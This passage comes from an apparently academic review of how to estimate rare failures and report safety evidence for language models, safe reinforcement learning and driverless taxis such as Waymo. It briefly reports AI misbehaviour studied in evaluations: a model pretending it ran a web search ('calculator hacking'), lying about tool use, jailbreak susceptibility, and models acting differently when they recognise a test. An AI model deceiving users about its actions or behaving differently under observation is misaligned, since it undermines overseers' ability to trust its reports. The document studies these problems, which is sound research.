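The experiments covered more than 300 events, with probabilities down to one in a billion, on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. For token events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. These estimates are crude, but plain sampling would need about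 300 million answers to have a 95% chance of producing even one instance of an event with a probability of one in 100 million.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different method, in which a program repeatedly alters a complete text and tends to keep changes that bring the text closer to the event. When Yang and colleagues ran this method on their events, it found none of those with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

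Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a relative of multilevel splitting that needs no separate proposal. It pauses many answers partway through and groups them by the model's internal activations. Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished answers look ordinary, two look as if they may turn toxic, and each has a weight of 0.01. The method generates 50 continuations from each group. Each ordinary one has a weight of 0.0196 and each suspicious one 0.0004, so each group's total weight stays the same.

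Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped; poor grouping only makes it more variable. Because the original model writes every token, researchers can also reuse the same answers if they later change what counts as toxic. An estimate that relies on a proposal trained for the old definition may fail under the new one.

### Rare failures across prompts

The methods so far use a fixed prompt. Other methods estimate how often a random prompt causes a failure, and fix the answer to each prompt by always picking the most likely token or taking a majority vote over many answers.

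*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* generates about 100,000 versions of a school mathematics problem by changing its names and numbers. The errors cluster heavily. In one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when one fraction was 2/7. A test set without that value would miss most of the model's failures. The clustering also makes importance sampling efficient. For one combination of problem and model, it reached the same precision as plain sampling with 156 times fewer answers.

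*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared four estimators on very small models with one, two or four layers. Each estimated how often a random input makes a given token the most likely next token, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Two estimators that search for suitable inputs often found none and returned zero. A third, which recombines parts of the model's activations, overestimated the rarest probabilities. The paper's own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations, was less biased, but its estimates varied more.

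The best estimator therefore depends on how serious each kind of error is. Parulekar and Liu's method did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, apart from a near tie on one model, and the overestimating method did best when underestimates were considered much worse. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in that sample, so the reference values for events that rare are uncertain by about half.

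*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. The prompts are random strings of 40 tokens, chosen with the help of a second model's vocabulary. The method applies multilevel splitting to these prompts, with the severity of the answer as the score. In one experiment, a failure was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. The estimated failure rate was 1.3% for GPT-5.4, based on 1,900 answers, and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, based on 3,700 answers. At the latter rate, a plain test with 3,700 answers would be expected to contain about one failure.

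These rates depend heavily on how the prompts are generated. For one model from Nvidia, the estimated rate of overlong answers was 54.5% when the prompts were drawn from its own vocabulary and 0.9% when they were drawn from another model's. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures are not estimates of failure rates in actual use. They checked four of their estimates against plain sampling, and all four agreed, but they do not claim that their estimates are accurate for much rarer failures.

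### Training the same model again

All of these methods describe one finished model. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then train it more briefly to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Users often fine-tune it further on their own data. Each stage involves chance, and a developer usually releases a model from a single run of the training process.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, five times each with different seeds, and sent every resulting model the same 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across the five runs. Random sampling of answers explains part of this spread, but alone would typically produce a range of at most about 4.6 percentage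 points.

With that much variation, detecting that a safety measure lowers the rate by 5 points would take about ten fine-tuning runs per method. The main finding was clear despite the variation, because harmless fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every case.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) repeated three versions of safety training on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with two seeds each. The rate of unsafe answers differed between seeds by at most 2.3 points, but the rate at which the models refused harmless requests differed by up to 8 points. Two runs can show that seeds matter, but they can't give a precise estimate of how much. If results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from two runs extends from about half the estimate to 32 times it.

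The largest experiment of this kind also included repeated pretraining runs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained, three on each of 25 different collections of text. They gave each model the same safety training with two seeds, which produced 150 models. Each of these answered 3,212 jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around safety training) 20 times each.

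The text collection accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models gave in, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for the remaining 19%. These shares are uncertain, with an interval from 16% to 59% for the pretraining run. When Chang and colleagues judged which of two collections gave safer models by picking one model from each, the result contradicted the averages of all six models per collection 23.4% of the time.

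The pretraining run mattered even more for which jailbreaks worked. Success rates across the jailbreaks correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run. The correlation was 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same text, hardly higher than the 0.779 between models trained on different text. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in safety training, but in only 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same text.

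Repeating a pretraining run from the same seed did not reproduce the original model's weaknesses, so the seed did not fix the outcome, as in Tetteh and Fleming's driving study. The correlation with the original was 0.844, much closer to the value for models from different seeds than to the value for models from a shared run. The likely cause is tiny differences in the order of calculations on graphics processors, whose effects grow during training.

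Tests of one released model can support claims about that model. A large enough test can bound its rate of harmful answers to a stated kind of prompt, and a single harmful answer disproves the claim that the training method always prevents them. But testing one model can't show how reliably the method works. If one training run gives an acceptable model, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of unacceptable models the method produces is 95%. The attacks that succeed on that model are also an unreliable guide to the weaknesses of the next one, even if the developer trains it the same way.

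Repeating only the safety training takes much less computation than repeating everything, but it misses the variation from pretraining, which is larger. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the rate measured on one model was typically 3.44 points away from the average for its text collection. Averaging one model from each of three pretraining runs reduces this error to 1.99 points. Based on the variance shares in the experiment, averaging three separate safety-training runs on a single pretrained model would reduce it only to about 3.0. The experiment was possible because the models were small. A single pretraining run for a model seven times as large, still far smaller than a leading commercial one, takes about 15,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor.

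## Observation of deployed systems

Public use puts systems through far more trials than any laboratory test does, and under real conditions. Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles for researchers to answer some safety questions that they couldn't answer on a test track. But failures in public use affect real people, and researchers can't control the conditions.

### How many miles a claim about deaths takes

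In a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove themselves. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a test episode, the formula for a clean test gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^(−8)) ≈ 275 million miles.

A driverless fleet would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This figure comes from applying the rule of three to miles driven. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

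Showing an improvement takes far more. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would fail the clean test 91% of the time. For a test that tolerates deaths, Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ₁ × [(z_α + z_β) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²,

where λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the fleet's. With 95% confidence and 80% power, this comes to 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would average about 124 deaths and the fleet 99, and the test has to tell those two counts apart. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

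| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Larger improvements take far fewer miles to show. For an 80% reduction in deaths, a test that uses exact probabilities and allows two deaths takes about 578 million miles and has 87% power. The formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. It relies on a normal approximation, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only for more than about 30 events.

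*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the human death rate has also changed, ranging from 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, a test with no deaths would need to cover only 224 million miles.

### What driverless taxis have shown

By the end of June 2026, the taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. Waymo compares its crash count with the number average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The last two rows are hypothetical and use Kalra and Paddock's national death rate. The final column gives the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate, treating the human rate as known.

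| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 20% |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 22% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 13% |
| Death, if there were none | 0 | 3.0 | 101% |
| Death, if there were three | 3 | 3.0 | 262% |

The first three outcomes have enough events for a firm conclusion. Even the count of three is enough, because human drivers would have had 58 such crashes. For deaths, the same mileage would be inconclusive even if there had been none. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, citing insufficient mileage.

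Results for single cities can also depend on very few events. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes there. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had no serious crashes 15% of the time.

The improvement is uneven across types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it and made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The difference in airbag deployments was not statistically significant for head-on or secondary crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) studies the mix of crash types across all US operators. This method requires no mileage data, but it can't show whether crashes have become rarer overall.

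Earlier peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers found similar reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85% fewer serious injuries in a study of about 57 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is outside the company, also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as the exception. Waymo's own data show an 84% reduction in injury crashes in Austin, so the result there may depend heavily on the choice of outcome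 and method.

### Roads, comparison groups and unreported crashes

More miles make these comparisons more precise but not fairer. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its mileage is still small, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results are therefore little evidence of how safe a fleet would be in a Minnesota winter.

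The human crash rate used for comparison depends on location. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the human rate by where its cars drive, down to small areas within each city. It can't adjust for time of day in the same way because the public mileage data are annual averages.

The comparison group includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. For a stricter comparison, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage insurance claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of the newest cars. The reductions were 88% and 92% against all drivers, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

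Unlike private cars, taxis also often drive empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and a crash can't injure someone who isn't in the car. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't settle how Waymo compares with human taxi drivers, for whom no suitable public data exist.

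Operators of driverless cars must report even minor contact, while many human drivers never report a crash to the police. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, criticises the Insurance Institute's comparison because data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human crash rate to account for them. If the correction is a division by 0.68, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% without it, instead of 82%. Waymo's cars would still appear safer, but an improvement of 20% could easily have been an artefact of such a correction.

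Missing records can also make the fleet look safer. Waymo needs the police report to count a crash as serious, and marks the case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication. Only three serious crashes are confirmed, and five more would lower the reduction from 95% to 86%.

A safety comparison can reverse if the two rates count different units. In 2022, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the national crash rate makes the fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

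### Simulating deployment before release

Developers of language models can use records of deployment to test the next model before its release. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has started doing this in its safety reviews. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next answer. A language model then grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. After release, the grading model checks real conversations with the new model in the same way.

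The study used about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for a naive forecast that repeats the previous model's rates. In the planned statistical test, the simulation did not beat the naive forecast overall.

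The simulation did better when rates changed. Among disallowed kinds of content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models, and the simulation predicted the direction of 12. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted the direction of only seven. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, the failure rate for requests about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% in the older tests, while the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers. Neither method predicted the rise in sexual content from 53 to 89 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2.

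Simulated conversations are also harder to recognise as tests than many standard safety and ability tests. Williams and colleagues had a language model judge whether records came from a test or from real use. For standard tests, such as programming tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios that check for scheming, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every group as tests. It labelled only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test should therefore be less likely to do so in the simulation.

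The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They separated these differences from the effect of using older conversations by repeating the simulation with GPT-5.4's own conversations, which removed only the latter. Without the environment differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

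Agreement after release does not show that the graders are accurate, since the same graders produced both rates. A kind of deception that they always miss would have a measured rate of zero in both. The conversations exclude business customers, programming tools and users who don't share their data, so the rates may differ for them.

Observation yields too little data on rare behaviours, as Eshra and colleagues also note. In their audit of 700,000 real conversations, Williams and colleagues assume that they would notice a new kind of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds and a 5% total chance of missing any, they can rule out only rates above 0.00286%, or about 20 cases in the sample. They give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance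 of seeing it is about 10%, and raising that to 95% would take 30 million conversations. Researchers can try to forecast such rates from small test sets, but these forecasts can't account for failures that depend on new tools or new uses.

### When the software changes

A fleet's mileage counts as one long test only if its software stays the same. At the roughly 4 million miles a week that Waymo reports, driving 275 million miles takes 69 weeks, and the company can hardly go that long without changing its software. Waymo's comparison pools all releases, so its result is an average over past versions, weighted by the distance each one drove.

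Such an average can hide a bad release. Suppose one version drove 10 million of the 271 million miles and had as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. It would add about 31 crashes to the total, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%. If a new release doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes, detecting the change with 80% power would take about 14 million miles, or three to four weeks. Detecting a doubling in the rate of serious crashes would take about 820 million miles, or four years.

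The old version's record still has some value if the new version resembles it. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher argues that Kalra and Paddock's approach ignores developers' confidence in a car before it goes on the road, and asks how much driving adds to that confidence. Suppose earlier evidence makes it 90% likely that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and 10% likely that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability of the lower rate rises from 90% to 98.6%. This result depends on the initial 90%, which a major software change could undermine.

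Violation rates can change considerably from one version of a language model to the next. In real use, OpenAI's models gave hateful answers at a rate of 11 per 100,000 with GPT-5, 38 with GPT-5.1, 18 with GPT-5.2 and 39 with GPT-5.4. The rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, though from a very low level. Half of the changes in rates of disallowed content were smaller than a factor of 1.5. Rates also changed while the model stayed the same, so some of the variation comes from users and from adjustments made after release.

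These versions differ by more than a random seed, so their differences don't measure the within-run correlation. But a fleet whose cars all run the same policy provides only one example of what the training method produces, however many miles it drives, just as a single training run does however long it is tested. Waymo bases its approval of new software on evaluations done before release, not on the fleet's record, and uses the crash data afterwards to check whether that process worked.

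## What papers report and what they should report

Papers in safe reinforcement learning base their claims on the training runs and test episodes that one research group can carry out, because they don't have millions of miles of driving to draw on. The table below covers nine experimental designs from 2025 and 2026, which are examples and not a random sample. Three come from papers with very different tasks. *SEVI* (2026) trains a real robot to plug in a USB connector. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to run simulated power systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) trains agents to reach a goal on a map without breaking safety rules.

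The last two columns assume that researchers saw no violations. They give 95% upper bounds on one policy's violation rate and on the share of training runs that produce a bad policy.

| Paper | Runs per method | Test episodes per policy | How the paper combines runs | Bound for one policy | Bound on share of bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS and colleagues | 1 | 10,000 | Reports each policy separately | 0.03% | 95% |
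| Tetteh and Fleming, tail-cost study | 3, sometimes 5 | 100 | Averages the runs, but every run must pass | 2.95% | 63%, or 45% with 5 runs |
| *SEVI* | 3 | 50 | Mean and standard deviation across runs | 5.8% | 63% |
| Pan and colleagues | 5 | 10 to 50 | Mean and 95% interval across runs | 26% to 5.8% | 45% |
| *SB-TRPO* | 5 | Last 50 of training | Mean and standard deviation across runs | 5.8% | 45% |
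| Tetteh and Fleming, driving study, hardest setting | 10 | 50 | Pools episodes, resamples runs for the interval | 5.8% | 26% |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 10 | 128 | Mean and 95% interval across runs | 2.3% | 26% |
| *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* | 10 | 1,000 | Pooled rate, interquartile mean and worst violation | 0.30% | 26% |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* | 10 | Counts violations during training | Mean and standard error across runs | None for the finished policy | 26% |

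The bound for one policy ranges from 0.03% to 26%, but the bound on bad runs is never below 26% because no design has more than ten runs. GS and colleagues have the strongest evidence about a single policy, but their evidence about a method is the weakest because they trained each algorithm only once. The last column also assumes that the test exposes every bad policy, but a short test often misses some.

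Some of the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest. *SB-TRPO* takes its results from the last 50 episodes of training, while the policy is still changing. Each update uses about 20 episodes, so the 50 episodes come from about three versions of the policy. For a hopping robot with a speed limit, the paper reports a safety probability of 1.0 ± 0.0 and an average cost of 0.00028. If both figures come from the same episodes, at least one episode contained a violation that was hidden by rounding. Reporting the raw number of episodes with violations would resolve this.

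*SEVI* tests each finished policy 50 times but counts unsafe events only during the three-hour training session before the test. It averaged 15 per session, with a standard deviation of 4, against 35 ± 3 for an older method. The gap is so wide that each of its three sessions must have had fewer unsafe events than any session of the older method. That gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible with three runs each. This is decent evidence that the robot learns more safely, but it doesn't show how often the finished policy acts unsafely.

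### How common small experiments are

Audits of neighbouring fields suggest that these numbers are typical or even high. Every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed in 2017 used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own paper, as Colas and colleagues point out. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 in which several agents learn to work together. A third of them gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and most used few training runs. Many left out the number of test episodes, without which a reader can't calculate any bound.

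Robotics papers have similar gaps. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, surveyed 13 papers on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. *RoboSeed* (2026) scores the evidence behind such models on five checks, one of which requires a complete evaluation of at least three training seeds. None of the models it evaluated passed that check. The benchmark in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) has hundreds of test sets but uses one training seed and one evaluation seed for each method.

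Most of these papers measure success rates, though, for which small samples are less of a problem than for rare violations.

### Dropping extreme data points

OmniSafe's *Case Study*, a documentation page that compares training methods, plots the rewards and costs of all training episodes from five runs. According to its captions, the plots leave out data points beyond three standard deviations. The page seems to come from a separate copy of the project's documentation, so the official version may differ. But researchers in many fields exclude outliers by the same rule, which can seriously damage evidence about safety.

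Suppose a fraction q of episodes have a cost of K and the rest have none. The average cost is qK and the standard deviation is K√[q(1 − q)], so each failure lies

√[(1 − q)/q]

standard deviations above the average. K has cancelled, so the size of the cost makes no difference. The result is greater than 3 whenever q is below 10%. The filter therefore deletes every failure of a policy that crashes in 9% of its episodes, and the policy looks as if it never crashes. The plots cover 10 million training steps per run. With episodes of 1,000 steps, that makes 50,000 episodes over five runs, of which the rule could delete nearly 5,000 failures.

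The error is smaller when costs vary smoothly. If they follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the filter removes the worst 1.8% of episodes and lowers the 1% CVaR from 5.6 to 3.8. Running more episodes doesn't correct this error, because the filter removes the same share of them.

The page compares methods partly by their "extremes", meaning their largest violations. Extremes measured after filtering would mainly reflect the filter's cutoff. The filter would remove nothing if each data point were the average of a whole run, since none of five numbers can be more than two standard deviations from their mean. A paper that filters its data therefore has to state what a data point is.

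If the filter only makes a plot readable, the paper can print the number of omitted points and the largest value next to the plot. Arkhangelskiy handles extreme results better. His main measure is the time a robot takes to complete a task, and he counts a dropped item or a safety stop as an infinite time. Those failures stay in the data, and the plotted curve levels off below 100%, with the gap equal to the share of failures.

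### Existing guidance

The best-known advice on small numbers of runs comes with rliable, a software library from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues. As Gorsane and colleagues summarise it, researchers should report the interquartile mean, bootstrap intervals computed by resampling the runs within each task, and performance profiles, which show what fraction of runs reaches each score. Performance profiles suit safety better than the interquartile mean, because one bad run out of ten appears as a 10% step in a profile of costs.

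On the checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, authors state whether they report suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. They can answer "yes" without repeating the training. *CondenseVLA* (2026) does so, and states that its intervals do not cover training randomness. *NS-VLA* (2026) also answers "yes", based mostly on variation between test episodes. It handles results of zero well, displaying them as the midpoint of a one-sided exact interval, plus or minus half the interval's width. With this convention, a test of 50 episodes without a violation would appear as 2.9% ± 2.9% instead of 0 ± 0.

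Other guidance asks for more. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and warn that even 30 can be too few if results are heavily skewed. If the behaviour of each agent matters, they recommend tolerance intervals, which cover a stated share of agents instead of the average. A safety paper can apply this idea through its worst run. With 95% confidence, the highest violation rate among ten runs is at least as high as that of 74% of all possible runs, but with five runs the figure is only 55%. (Both figures assume enough test episodes to measure each rate well.)

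*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) recommends reporting the number and severity of violations, and warns that reporting only the best run can hide unsafe failures. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends describing failures in words, along with the starting conditions and the criteria for success.

| Guidance | Training runs | Intervals | Rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
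| rliable | Makes the most of few runs by combining tasks | Bootstrap | Profiles show bad runs, the interquartile mean discards them |
| NeurIPS checklist question | Sets no number | Error bars or similar | Not mentioned |
| Patterson and colleagues | More than 5, sometimes more than 30 | Tolerance intervals if each agent matters | More runs if results are skewed |
| *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* | At least 10, preferably 30 | 95%, calculated across runs | More runs for tail measures, no trimming of tails |
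| *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* | Not its subject | Confidence sequence if the test stops early | About 100 trials per rate, for a margin of 10 points |
| *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* | Report the number | Variation across seeds | Report the severity of violations |

A margin of 10 percentage points is fine for a success rate of 60% but useless for a violation rate of 0.1%. For rates near 0 or 100%, *Physical AI* recommends exact or Wilson intervals, and medicine already has the rule of three for trials in which no harm was observed.

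Many safety papers claim that a new method earns more reward and is as safe as the old one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* explains why a non-significant difference doesn't support this claim, since a small experiment is likely to produce one even if the new method is less safe. Researchers should decide in advance how much less safe the new method may be, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within that margin. On the medium setting of the driving study, the interval for the change in catastrophe rate went up to +14.0 percentage points, so the result supports a claim of equal safety only if 14 more catastrophes per 100 episodes would be acceptable.

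### A proposed reporting standard

The following standard is a proposal that no journal or conference has adopted. It combines the existing advice with separate bounds for policies and methods. A paper that claims safety would report:

1. The claim, with a number in it, and whether it concerns particular policies or the training method.
2. The definition of a violation and, for a claim about a method, of a bad run.
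3. The number of violations and test episodes in each run, as whole numbers.
4. The worst run, with a description of what went wrong in it.
5. A 95% upper bound on the violation rate of the policies, and another on the share of bad runs.
6. How the researchers chose which saved version of each policy to test, and whether they used the same episodes for the choice and the test.
7. How many different scenarios the test contained, and which of them the runs shared.
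8. How many runs the researchers started, finished and excluded, with the reason for each exclusion and the results with those runs included.
9. The number of runs and episodes fixed in advance and the reason for it, or the stopping rule of a sequential test.

At least one paper already gives an interval for new training runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains each version of its method 50 times. When all 50 runs reach a certain stage of the task, the paper reports a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100% for the probability that a new run will do so. The same calculation works for the share of runs that pass a safety test.

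The seventh item matters because extra runs can't make up for a lack of scenarios, as Reveron-Fonseca found with a fixed set of test maps. The choice of scenarios can also change the result. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which an algorithm called QMIX outperformed one called VDN across 14 maps of a strategy game. When they kept only six of the maps, two from each level of difficulty, the difference disappeared. Researchers should therefore fix the scenarios, as well as the number of runs, before they see any results.

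*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises writing down the criteria for excluding runs before the experiment and never excluding a run because of its score. It adds that a crash is often a result in itself. If 5% of training runs crash and the researchers replace them without reporting it, users of the method will still face a 5% crash rate.

### The standard applied to an invented study

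Suppose a group trains a simulated warehouse robot five times and tests each policy for 200 episodes. The fourth policy has two collisions and the others have none. The group could report these results under the standard as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Policy level: each policy has a collision rate below 1.5%. No claim about the method's reliability |
| Violation | Any contact with a shelf or a person during an episode. A bad run is one whose policy has a violation in its 200-episode test |
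| Counts | 0, 0, 0, 2 and 0 violations, each in 200 episodes |
| Worst run | Run 4, with 2 violations in 200 episodes. Both times the robot reversed into a shelf |
| Upper bounds for the policies | 1.5% for a policy without violations, taken alone. 0.63% for the average of the five. 4.1% for run 4, allowing for five comparisons |
| Upper bound on the share of bad runs | 66% |
| Saved version | The last one from each run, with no selection |
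| Scenarios | 1,000 different layouts, none shared between runs |
| Excluded runs | None. Five started and five finished |
| Sample size | Fixed before training. A policy with a rate of 1.5% has a 95% chance of at least one violation in 200 episodes |

A conventional results table would report this method's safety rate as 99.8% ± 0.4%, and the interquartile mean would be 100%. Neither figure shows that one of the five runs failed the test. The 66% bound comes from the exact binomial formula for one failure in five trials.

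The group also can't dismiss run 4 as a bad seed. If all five policies had the same collision rate, two collisions would still fall in the same run 20% of the time.

| The data permit | The data do not permit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Two of 1,000 test episodes had a collision, both in one of five runs." | "Our method is 99.8% safe." | The percentage describes five policies and has no margin of error |
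| "With 95% confidence, these five policies average fewer than 0.63% collisions." | "Policies trained with our method collide in fewer than 0.63% of episodes." | Five runs can't rule out much worse policies from new runs |
| "One of five runs failed the test. For new runs, the share could be as high as 66%." | "Our method reliably produces safe policies." | The claim needs far more runs |
| "The first policy has a collision rate below 1.5%, with 95% confidence." | "Four of the five policies never collide." | A policy that collides in 1% of episodes passes this test 13% of the time |
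| "Both collisions came from run 4." | "Run 4 was an outlier." | Equal policies would often produce the same pattern |

The permitted statements apply only to layouts like those in the test. If a developer chooses one of the four policies because it had no collisions, the bound should account for the choice among five, which raises it from 1.5% to 2.3%. If the chosen policy then had no collisions on 200 new layouts, the bound would return to 1.5%.

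### The cost to small laboratories

Small laboratories can meet most of this standard at almost no cost, because researchers already have the counts, the worst run and the list of excluded runs. The standard also sets no minimum number of runs. But a small laboratory that reports an upper bound of 63% on the share of bad runs will look worse than a competitor that reports only an average, and the obvious way to lower the bound is to do more training runs, which rich laboratories can more easily afford.

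Faster simulators greatly reduce the computing time for some tasks. Pan and colleagues ran both the simulation and the training on a graphics processor, which made training 8 to 780 times faster. On the task with the largest gain, in which 12 batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads share a network, one run takes 79 seconds. The 59 runs needed for a 5% bound would take 78 minutes on one workstation, compared with 42 days using the slowest older software. Even so, Pan and colleagues used only five seeds per task, so faster computation alone doesn't seem to lead researchers to use more seeds.

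Many tasks don't get this benefit. Training the quadrotor's task policy in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* takes 12.75 hours on one processor, so 59 runs would take a month. With *SEVI*'s three-hour sessions, 59 runs would take 177 hours of robot time for each method. A fast simulator also can't show how often a real robot fails in ways the simulator leaves out.

A laboratory can also limit its claim to the policies it trained, which is always possible and requires no extra runs. With three runs, it can make a strong claim about those three policies if it tests them long enough. This claim is less useful to other researchers, who will train their own policies. Publishing the trained policies makes it more useful, since other people can then use them or test them further.

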